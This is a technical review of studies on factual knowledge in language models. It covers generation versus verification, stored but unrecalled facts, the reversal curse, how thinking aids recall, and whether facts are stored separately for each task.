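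Models generally failed at both tasks on the oldest and least covered facts, did better at verification than at producing an answer on those in between, and succeeded at both on recent, well-covered facts. They reached this last stage earliest for the share index and never fully reached it for the lottery. The experiments with invented facts would predict this order.

The average scores are less convincing. The table gives percentages from Davidson and colleagues for the three datasets combined, with the models on their low thinking setting. The last column shows their verification scores after the rescaling for guessing.

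| Model | Generation | Verification | Verification, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues subtract the generation score in the first column from the verification score in the second and conclude that the gap is wider in smaller models. After rescaling, five of the models have almost no gap. Their verification scores are nearly what they would be if the models could judge only the facts they could also generate and guessed at random on the rest. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap on the original measure, 39 points, even though its verification score is below chance. It also refused many of the open questions, which lowered its generation score, whereas no model refused to judge a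 statement.

The averages may hide gaps in opposite directions. Verification was clearly ahead on basketball scores from around 2013, even after rescaling, so it must have been level or behind elsewhere. A model could also reject some false numbers with only partial knowledge. The altered basketball scores were off by up to ten points, so remembering who won was sometimes enough to rule them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes based its verdict on assumptions about the prompt rather than on the fact itself. It accepted one set of lottery numbers because statements in such prompts are often accurate, and rejected another as a probable test of hallucination.

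Without the training data, the study can't establish that exposure caused the pattern, only that the pattern fits that explanation. The datasets also differ in more than press coverage, since a lottery result has six numbers to get right and a closing price has one. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) uses a better measure of exposure. The researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote 9,108 academic papers, and used citation counts to estimate how often each paper appears in training data. Searches of two openly available training collections confirmed that highly cited papers appear more often. Error rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. This supports the link between exposure and generation, but not the claim that verification needs less exposure.

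More thinking did not help the GPT and Gemini models generate facts. It made the GPT models more likely to accept statements, both true and false. When GPT 5.4 mini went from low to medium thinking, the share of true statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. Different models also shared errors. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

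Davidson and colleagues used a fourth dataset, the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart, to look for traces of outdated answers. Only one song can be number three in a given week, so accepting two must be an error. The false candidate was either a random song from the top ten or the song that held the same rank up to five weeks earlier or later. GPT 5.4's odds of rejecting the candidate were about 42% lower when it came from a nearby week, and Gemini 3 Flash's were about 37% lower. The effect was strongest for songs from one week away. GPT 5.4 confused the correct week with earlier weeks more than with later ones, as we would expect if outdated answers were causing the errors. Gemini 3 Flash confused it with earlier and later weeks about equally. A song that held the rank a week later is not an outdated answer, so Gemini was probably mixing up neighbouring dates.

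### Findings of no gap, or a reversed one

Song and colleagues took their factual questions, on which they found almost no gap, from Natural Questions, a set of queries people had typed into a search engine. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these facts appeared often enough in the Qwen 2 models' training data for the models to generate answers as well as they could verify them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy, which was only 14% at 1.5 billion parameters and 41% at 72 billion.

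The way Song and colleagues measured the gap is a more likely explanation. A model that filters its own answers has to reject the errors it rates most plausible, and it cannot select a right answer it never wrote. Gekhman and colleagues' results show how much the second problem matters. They trained a classifier on the internal vectors of their three models to pick the best of 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when they added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing. Lu and colleagues likewise found that models gained little from judging their own answers and more from judging those of other model families.

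*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the reverse in two of three older models, which were less accurate at judging answers than at producing them. GPT-4 answered 88% of 905 quiz questions correctly, but only 80% of its judgments were right. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 79% and 62%. PaLM 2 was better at judging, with 66% of its answers and 70% of its judgments correct. The models graded whole free-form responses from other models, using marking schemes they had written themselves. Much of the drop came from grading Vicuna-13B, a weak model that often added new questions to its answers. GPT-4's judgments of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were 88% and 87% accurate, about the same as its own answers.

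However, Vicuna's bad responses do not fully explain GPT-3.5's trouble judging answers. GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's answers with 78% accuracy, but 88% of those answers were right, so it would have scored about ten points higher by approving them all.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) is often cited for the claim that models can produce what they do not understand. It tests understanding by having models choose among candidate answers or answer questions about their own output, and it covers both text and images. Its hypothesis also compares models with people, proposing that models understand less than one would expect of humans who generate equally well. A model could therefore be better at judging facts than at producing them and still fit the hypothesis, as long as the difference is larger in people.

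## Facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model gets a question wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it for that prompt. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures, which call for different remedies. More training data could help with a missing fact, while a stored fact needs a better method of retrieval. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tried to tell the two failures apart by testing each fact with ten prompts.

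### Encoded facts and known facts

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which most developers probably include in their training data. According to one article, three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Glasgow band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model encodes this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to just before Paterson's name and let it continue. Bare text suits chat-tuned models less well, so a second prompt keeps the passage but ends with a question about the bassist. The model answers both prompts without first generating any reasoning.

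Four more questions omit the passage. Two forward questions name the band and ask for the bassist, following the order of the article. Two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band. Each direction has one formal and one conversational wording. The remaining four prompts are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

If $c$ of the eight sampled answers to a prompt $q$ are right and $i$ are wrong, the grade is $g(q) = c/(c+i)$. With $E$ for the two passage prompts and $Q$ for the four open questions, the definitions are

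$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q$$

Calderon and colleagues apply the second definition with the model's thinking turned on and off, which gives five possible profiles for a fact. The table shows what a model would have to do with the Love and Money fact for it to fit each profile, and the percentage of all 2,150 facts that fit each profile for three of the 13 models.

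| Profile | Names Paterson after the passage | All four questions right, answering directly | All four right with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
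| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts, respectively. They failed to recall 26% and 34% without thinking, and still failed to recall 11% and 12% with thinking.

By these definitions, a fact is encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, and known only if it passes all four others. Calderon and colleagues argue that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that it is stored, whereas knowledge should not depend on the wording or direction of a question. This is reasonable, but the scoring alone creates a gap between the two measures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six prompts, with or without a passage, and that its results are independent. It would encode 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) and know only 66% of them ($0.9^4$), which is close to GPT-5's results. Real results are not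 independent, because a model that lacks a fact will fail all six prompts. Still, some of the measured gap must come from the scoring.

The forward questions make a fairer comparison with the passage prompts, since they have the same answer. GPT-5 got both forward questions right for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions right for 74%, and all four right for about 65%. These figures imply that it had trouble in both directions with only about 8% of its encoded facts. For another 27% or so, it succeeded in one direction and failed in the other. (Wording made little difference on average in this study, so direction matters more here.)

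Calderon and colleagues still found nearly complete encoding in the strongest models with the threshold as high as 0.99, but changing the threshold doesn't remove the asymmetry between "at least one" and "every". One faulty question among a fact's four would also be enough for the fact to be classed as unknown. The researchers checked by hand the 237 facts on which their four strongest models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three errors, so bad questions probably explain only a small part of the recall failures.

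### Model size and rare facts

Larger Gemma 3 models directly recalled a larger share of the facts they encoded: 6% for the 1B model, 24% for the 4B, 37% for the 12B and 47% for the 27B. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the Gemma 3 results that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. The share of all facts that a model encoded but did not directly recall rose from 13% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 27 billion, but the larger models also had many more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

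Near-complete encoding also depends on which facts are tested. These facts came from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which hold fairly prominent information. GPT-4.1 encoded 96% of them, but it answered only 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly in tests by Faghih and colleagues. The Wikipedia results can't show how many of those harder facts it has stored.

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The recall gap is about four times the encoding gap, and the researchers infer that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to recall.

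But when encoding rates are this close to 100%, the gap between them in percentage points can only be small. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of rare facts and 0.5% of popular ones, so failure was about 11 times as likely for rare facts. Among the facts it had encoded, it failed to recall 36.7% of rare ones and 15.4% of popular ones, which is 2.4 times as likely. Rarity therefore makes both problems worse, but far more of this model's errors on rare facts still come from recall than from encoding.

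### The reversal curse

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts from reverse questions than from forward ones. Older models showed a stronger form of this effect. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 versions of each sentence, all with the name and description in the same order.

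The largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time when the description came first in training, but never when the name came first. After name-first training, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama 7B failed in the same way, and including other celebrities' facts in both orders in training did not help.

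Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real families. It correctly named the parents of famous people 79% of the time. When asked for the famous child of each parent it had named correctly, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less well controlled than the one with invented celebrities, because it used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. The parents' names are also probably much rarer in its training data than the celebrities'.

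GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was already in the prompt, so the failure is not one of logic. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it comes from how training works. A training step on "A is B" adjusts the parameters so that A makes B more probable, but it doesn't require the model to predict A from B.

Calderon and colleagues think that recent models do store the link in both directions, because the disadvantage of reverse questions disappeared on multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers reason that if a model had no link between Paterson and the band Love and Money, seeing the band's name in a list should not help it.

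Answer options could help a model just by making guessing easier. The researchers shuffled the options, and a model that picks at random would pass a question less than 3% of the time, so blind guessing is not a serious worry. Educated guessing is harder to rule out. When asked which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, a model can eliminate the option "Friends Again" without knowing the answer.

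Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide a better test in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They trained six models on the invented celebrities, then asked for the name that matched a description, both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with four names. The models were Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B. The table gives the range of scores across the six.

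| Order in the training sentences | Open question | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After description-first training, the models could usually write the right name but did no better than chance at picking it from a list. If options made guessing easier, they should have helped in both rows. Both training orders put the name and description in the same sentence, so the models could not have been choosing whichever name had appeared with the description. The wrong options were other celebrities from the same set, so the models could not identify the answer by familiarity.

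A better explanation is that the models recall facts by starting from names. Given a list of names, a model can recall the description that belongs to each one, but only if the name came before the description in training. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking the two Llama 2 models and the two Vicuna models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer. The fact began with a name at least 70% of the time, and usually more than 90%. In one case, after training in which descriptions came before names, Llama 2 13B started from the wrong name and credited Xavier Pendleton with a symphony that its training data had attributed to Uriah Hawthorne.

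This supports Calderon and colleagues' view that a model can store a fact and fail to recall it from a reverse question. It weakens their claim that success on multiple-choice questions shows a link in both directions. The option "Love and Money" gives the model the name that comes first in the Wikipedia article, from which it can recall Paterson in the usual direction. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in models up to Llama 3 70B, so this explanation is likely but not established for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

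Even a model that can recall a fact in both directions may not store it as a single two-way link. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to restore hidden parts of sentences, which sometimes meant predicting the first name in a sentence from the rest of it. On invented celebrities, BERT-large then answered 86% of reverse questions correctly and Gemma 3 4B answered 45%, compared with almost none after ordinary next-word training. Reverse accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the first name.

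They then compared the activity of the MLP neurons when the trained models completed a fact and when they completed its reversal. The two patterns were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish pairs made up of a fact and its reversal from other pairs of facts. The models seem to have stored the two separately, although a classifier this simple could miss a more complicated connection between them.

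### How thinking helps when there is nothing to deduce

Thinking solves much of the recall problem. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model encoded but did not recall when answering directly, and less than 20% of those the model did not encode. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones, so the gap between them shrank from 9 points to 2. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

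It is not obvious why thinking helps models recall facts. Writing out intermediate steps helps with a long calculation, but the name of a bassist can't be deduced step by step. In models trained to think, thinking also made right answers more consistent, so Calderon and colleagues reject the explanation that it just makes answers more varied and one of them more likely to be right by luck. The 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 wrote out their thinking only because they were prompted to. With thinking, they got at least one right answer more often but gave right answers less consistently, which is the pattern that luck would produce.

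Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 32B, which can all answer with thinking switched on or off. They used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 1,000 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 100 answers and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the standard estimate is

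$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@100 is 100%. The advantage of thinking persisted as $k$ grew for all three models, and often widened. For Qwen 3 32B on SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at high $k$. This suggests that thinking does more than promote answers that were already fairly likely, since a model without thinking would find those after enough attempts and the advantage would shrink.

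Some of this may still be guessing. For example, if a model gives 100 varied answers to the SimpleQA question about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, one could easily be right by luck. This is less of a concern for questions about spouses and authors, because there are far too many possible names. Deduction is an unlikely explanation, because thinking did not clearly help more on the roughly 10% of SimpleQA questions that need several steps.

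Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. The model computes a new vector at every layer for each token of padding, and its attention heads can draw on these vectors when it writes the answer. On SimpleQA, however, padding beyond about 2,000 tokens made results worse.

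With its real thinking, the model scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions, so meaningless padding produced most of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, padding never fully matched real thinking, which suggests that the content of the thinking also matters.

The thinking often contained facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from thinking, and the facts helped much more than padding of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one wrong name without thinking and another with padding, but answered correctly when the prompt contained the facts it had listed about the other kings.

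The researchers call this factual priming. The Nepal example is close to counting, so it is not the purest case of recall. The extracted facts could also mention the right answer in another context. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but did not disappear. Priming may also partly explain why models do so well on Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, since the Wikipedia passage supplies about 100 words of related facts.

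The facts a model recalls as hints for itself can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every fact extracted from the model's thinking, using a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. On SimpleQA, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. A difference remained, but it looks considerably smaller. A fitted line relating accuracy with false facts to accuracy without them had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA and 0.86 on the other questions, where 1 would mean that false facts did not matter.

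Keeping only the attempts that stated at least one fact and no false ones would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other questions. The check relied on web search, so these gains would not come from the model's memory alone.

Davidson and colleagues found that more thinking did not help GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models produce share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. This does not necessarily conflict with the results above, because their experiment compared more thinking with less, and the padding results suggest that the benefit levels off. Related facts are also unlikely to help much with a string of lottery numbers.

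### Right answers that a model never writes

A behavioral test can find a stored fact only if one of its prompts gets the model to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, the study with the question about who makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gekhman and colleagues instead looked for facts in the model's internal vectors. They used the classifier that had picked the best of 1,000 sampled answers. The classifier predicts whether a proposed answer is right by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for the question and answer. Its training questions did not cover the facts in the test.

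They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each right candidate answer with each wrong one and counting how often the right one scored higher. For the Volvo B58, two candidates were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, giving eight pairs. Ranking the answers by Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing them ordered only three pairs correctly, because the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Ranking them by its true-or-false judgments ordered five pairs correctly, and ranking them by the classifier's scores ordered all eight correctly. Averaged over Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the classifier's score was 40% higher than the best score based on the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

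For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those that the model had never got right. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the model's probability of writing the answer to be below 1%.

The classifier could rank an answer first by luck when there are few wrong candidates, but 1,000 attempts usually produce many. It is also unlikely to have favored the added answers just because the model rarely writes them. In its training examples, the right answers were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from further sampling, so it would have learned to disfavor answers the model rarely writes. However, each question had only one wording, so an answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts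 might have appeared with another prompt.

Further training can bring out some of these answers. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions directly. This training makes answers that a grader accepts more probable and answers it rejects less probable. They then tested the models on facts that the training questions did not cover. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen. Ordinary training on the correct answers changed these scores by less than three points, so learning the expected style of answer cannot explain much of the gain.

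With 256 attempts at a question, the original models could usually find the answers that the trained models gave on their first attempt, so the training mostly raised the probability of right answers that had been unlikely. The trained models also correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions that the original models had failed to answer in 128 attempts, though some of those answers may be better guesses rather than recovered facts. Training produced no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the original models got only about 4% to 5% of questions right. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models rarely write a right answer for the training to reward.

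## Whether each task has its own store of a fact

If a model writes "Paris" after an open question but picks the wrong city from a list, it may have one record of the fact and fail to retrieve it when given the list. Or it may need a separate record for each task and have learned only one. Elhelo and colleagues argue that models store facts at least partly separately for different tasks. They tracked facts through the training of two models. In four others, they searched for the parameters behind one fact on one task, then switched those parameters off while the models were reasoning.

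### Facts during training

If a model stores each fact only once, it should become able to use the fact on every task it can already do at the same time. For example, if it can already handle multiple-choice questions, it should be able to pick Paris from a list as soon as it can write "Paris" itself. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. They tested for it in OLMo-3-7B because its developers have released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used 105: 100 from the main stage of pretraining, about 14,000 training steps apart, two from later stages of pretraining, and three from the tuning for chat.

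The 230 facts are split equally among five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the cities of company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play. The researchers tested each fact on all six tasks, including completion and verification, with ten wordings per task.

A fact $f$ emerges on a task $t$ at the first checkpoint where the model gives the right answer's first token a probability above 0.6, after correction for chance and averaged over the wordings. This checkpoint is $E(f,t)$. The task itself emerges at $E(\cdot,t)$, the first checkpoint where at least 25% of facts pass. If $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest checkpoint at which the fact emerges on any other task, co-emergence requires

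$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Open questions emerged as a task at step 85,000. Suppose the capital of France emerged on completion at step 70,000. The fact should then pass on open questions by step 85,000, the later of the two steps. If it does, the case is consistent with co-emergence. Now suppose the capital of Kenya emerged on completion at step 113,000. The model could already answer open questions, so this fact should pass on them at step 113,000 too. If it first passes at step 127,000, the case violates co-emergence.

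Elhelo and colleagues started with 1,380 pairs of a fact and a task. They dropped 174 because the fact emerged on that task before any other, which leaves nothing to test. They dropped another 175 that broke the inequality at a checkpoint where the model had temporarily lost either the task or the fact. Of the remaining 1,031 pairs, 47.9% were violations. Counting the 175 as violations would raise the rate to 55%. The rate for OLMo-3.1-32B was 50.3%. Changing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference to the 7B model's rate, but at 0.8 the 32B model's rate fell to 33.5%.

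Once a task has emerged, the test requires a fact to appear on it at the same checkpoint where the fact first appears on any other task. This is very strict, because a fact that appears one checkpoint late counts the same as one that never appears.

Violations were much more common in one direction. The table shows how often a fact that had emerged on one task also emerged on another in time.

| The fact had emerged on | Verification | Other tasks |
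|---|---|---|
| A generation task | 76–94% | 40–90% |
| A discrimination task | 63–70% | 3–42% |

Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing or judging an answer requires less knowledge of a fact than producing it does. This is plausible, but part of the asymmetry comes from the order in which the tasks emerged. Completion and fill-in-the-blank emerged at step 70,000, open questions at 85,000, multiple choice at 99,000, choosing the wrong option at 868,000, and verification only near the end of pretraining. A fact that emerges on completion at step 200,000 therefore has more than 600,000 steps to become available for choosing the wrong option. A fact that emerges on choosing the wrong option has no such period to become available for completion, because completion emerged much earlier. Multiple choice is a fairer comparison, since it emerged soon after the generation tasks. It was still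 a weak source, with rates of at most 42% on every task except verification.

### Partial competence at a task

A task counts as emerged when a quarter of the facts pass on it, but the inequality then requires every fact that passes on another task to pass on this one too. A model with a single record per fact could easily violate this. Suppose that each record has a strength that grows with training, and that completing a sentence requires a strength of 1 while answering an open question requires 2. Open questions count as emerged when a quarter of the facts have reached 2. A fact with a strength of 1.5 then passes on completion but fails on open questions, which violates the inequality even though the model stores the fact only once.

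This account also predicts an asymmetry, because any record strong enough for a demanding task is also strong enough for an easier one, but not vice versa. The suggestion that discrimination tasks require less knowledge fits a single record at least as well as separate ones. The training results are good evidence that facts don't become available on all tasks at once, but only weak evidence about how many records there are.

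More behavioral tests of this kind might not settle the matter either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task, and all reached 100% accuracy. But the smallest group of units they found that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Verification first or last

Verification was the last task to emerge in OLMo-3-7B, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to verify invented facts before they could produce them. The studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues used chat-tuned models so that poor question-answering would not distort the results. Those models could already do both tasks, so the experiment measured when they learned each fact. Most of the OLMo checkpoints predate chat tuning, so the model first had to learn to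 respond to an instruction such as "Determine whether the following statement is True or False". It could have known a fact for most of its training before it learned to do this.

The scoring differed too. The models in the invented-fact study reasoned before giving a verdict, while OLMo had to assign high probability to the right word immediately. A model that judges 70% of statements correctly is clearly better than chance, and Davidson and colleagues could see that in their curves. But after correction for chance, 70% becomes 0.4, which would not meet the threshold of 0.6 used for OLMo. The false statements in the invented-fact study may also have been easier to reject, because they paired an invented name with a real one, while those given to OLMo used another answer from the same relation, such as the wrong capital.

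The OLMo results can't show whether a model that can already verify statements learns to verify a new fact before it can produce it. Verification emerged with only three checkpoints left, when the model had already learned most of the facts through other tasks. Multiple choice is a better test, and the two studies roughly agree on it. When OLMo could pick an answer from a list, it often could not yet write that answer. Davidson and colleagues leave open whether verification also comes first at the scale of pretraining. One way to find out would be to train each OLMo checkpoint briefly to judge statements about unrelated facts, then repeat the test.

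### The variance test

Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether some facts are unusually easy or hard on particular tasks. They reasoned that with a shared store, the log-probability of a right answer should be the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. They fitted

$$\log q(f,t,w) = m + a_f + b_t + g_{f,t} + e_{f,t,w}$$

where $q(f,t,w)$ is the chance-corrected probability of the right answer with wording $w$, $m$ is the overall average, $a_f$ and $b_t$ are the terms for the fact and the task, and $e_{f,t,w}$ is the variation between wordings. The interaction $g_{f,t}$ is whatever is peculiar to one fact on one task, and it should be zero if the store is shared. The table shows each term's share of the variance in OLMo-3-7B, in percent.

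| Term | Early in training | End of main pretraining stage | Final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 84 | 60 | 3 |
| Fact | 3 | 10 | 35 |
| Interaction of fact and task | 4 | 10 | 23 |
| Wording | 9 | 19 | 39 |

The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint. Variation between wordings would by itself put about 3 or 4 points into the interaction term in the final model, so chance explains little of the 23%. A model with a single store could still produce a large interaction, because the result depends on the scale. Suppose that each fact has one strength and each task one difficulty, and that the log-odds of a right answer are the strength minus the difficulty. Strengths of 4 and 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3 give these probabilities:

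| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Well-learned fact | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Poorly learned fact | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The two facts differ by 3 in log-odds on both tasks. Their log-probabilities differ by 0.3 on the easy task and 1.8 on the hard one, because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise. The test would therefore show an interaction, even though the example has no effect specific to one fact on one task.

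Probabilities near chance distort the scale even more. On multiple choice, a probability of 0.2575 becomes 0.01 after correction for chance, and its logarithm is −4.6. A probability of 0.25 becomes zero, and its logarithm is set to −16.1 because Elhelo and colleagues add 0.0000001 before taking logarithms. The step from 0.25 to 0.2575 therefore counts for more than twice as much as the step from 0.2575 to certainty. The interaction's share in the final model was 23% with the correction for chance and 41% without it.

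The interaction also includes differences between relations. The 230 facts come from five relations, each with its own prompts for every task. If OLMo judged statements about capitals well but statements about musicians badly, perhaps because of awkward prompts, the interaction would grow even if the model stored each fact only once.

Reversals would be much stronger evidence of separate stores. If a model consistently did better on France than on Kenya with open questions but better on Kenya with multiple choice, no change of scale could remove the difference. The variance test doesn't distinguish reversals from the harmless kind of interaction in the example.

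### Finding the parameters for one fact on one task

Elhelo and colleagues looked at storage more directly with ablation, which means switching off parts of a network to see what stops working. They tried to find attention heads and MLP neurons that a model needs for one fact on one task and for nothing else. The models were chat-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Gemma 2 9B and, for two of the relations, Gemma 2 27B. They used the same tasks as before, but dropped completion and added some two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis.

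The method comes from *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023). It learns a mask, which is a list of which heads and neurons are on and which are off. Each component has an adjustable number that starts at 0.5, and the component is off if its number ends up below 0.5. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses the slope of the smooth function that produces the number. Training runs for 2,500 steps and changes only these numbers, not the model's own parameters.

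The training minimizes the sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$$

Let $p(f,t)$ be the intact model's probability for the first token of the right answer, and $p_{\text{off}}(f,t)$ the probability with the selected components off. The necessity term pushes the target down to the chance level $c$:

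$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nec}} = \big(p_{\text{off}}(f,t) - c\big)^2$$

On discrimination tasks, an extra term raises the probability of the wrong options, so that the model changes its answer rather than losing the ability to do the task.

For the sufficiency term, the researchers replace "France" in the prompt with a meaningless string such as "xx", so that the model no longer has what it needs to answer. They then copy in the selected components' activity from a run with the original prompt. If $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the resulting probability, the term is

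$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \big(p_{\text{copy}}(f,t) - p(f,t)\big)^2$$

The specificity term penalizes any effect on other facts $f'$ on the same task, or on the same fact on other tasks $t'$. For switching off, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = \underset{f' \neq f}{\text{mean}}\big(p_{\text{off}}(f',t) - p(f',t)\big)^2 + \sum_{t' \neq t}\big(p_{\text{off}}(f,t') - p(f,t')\big)^2$$

and a matching expression covers the copying. The sparsity term is the share of heads selected plus the share of neurons selected, with a weight $\beta$ of 10 (100 for Gemma 2 27B), which keeps the selection small.

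The researchers used only facts that a model answered well on every task, with at least 75% accuracy on generation tasks and 85% on discrimination tasks, so they looked for separate storage where the answers agreed. They trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others. They did not let the masks for different tasks share any components. To check for damage, they held back a quarter of the other facts.

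For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Copying the components' activity into a prompt without the country's name restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The other relations and models gave similar results. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on the target dropped by 10% to 93%, and accuracy on everything else changed by at most 2%.

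Elhelo and colleagues give each mask an entanglement score, which is low when the mask removes its target without damaging anything else. The score is the average of the share of target performance that remains, the average change in performance on other facts, and the average change on other tasks. A mask that removes 80% of the target performance and changes performance on other facts by 2% and on other tasks by 4% scores (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.09.

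| Task | Average entanglement score |
|---|---|
| Open question | 0.12 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.13 |
| Two-step questions | 0.09 |
| Multiple choice | 0.15 |
| Choosing the wrong option | 0.24 |
| Verification | 0.25 |

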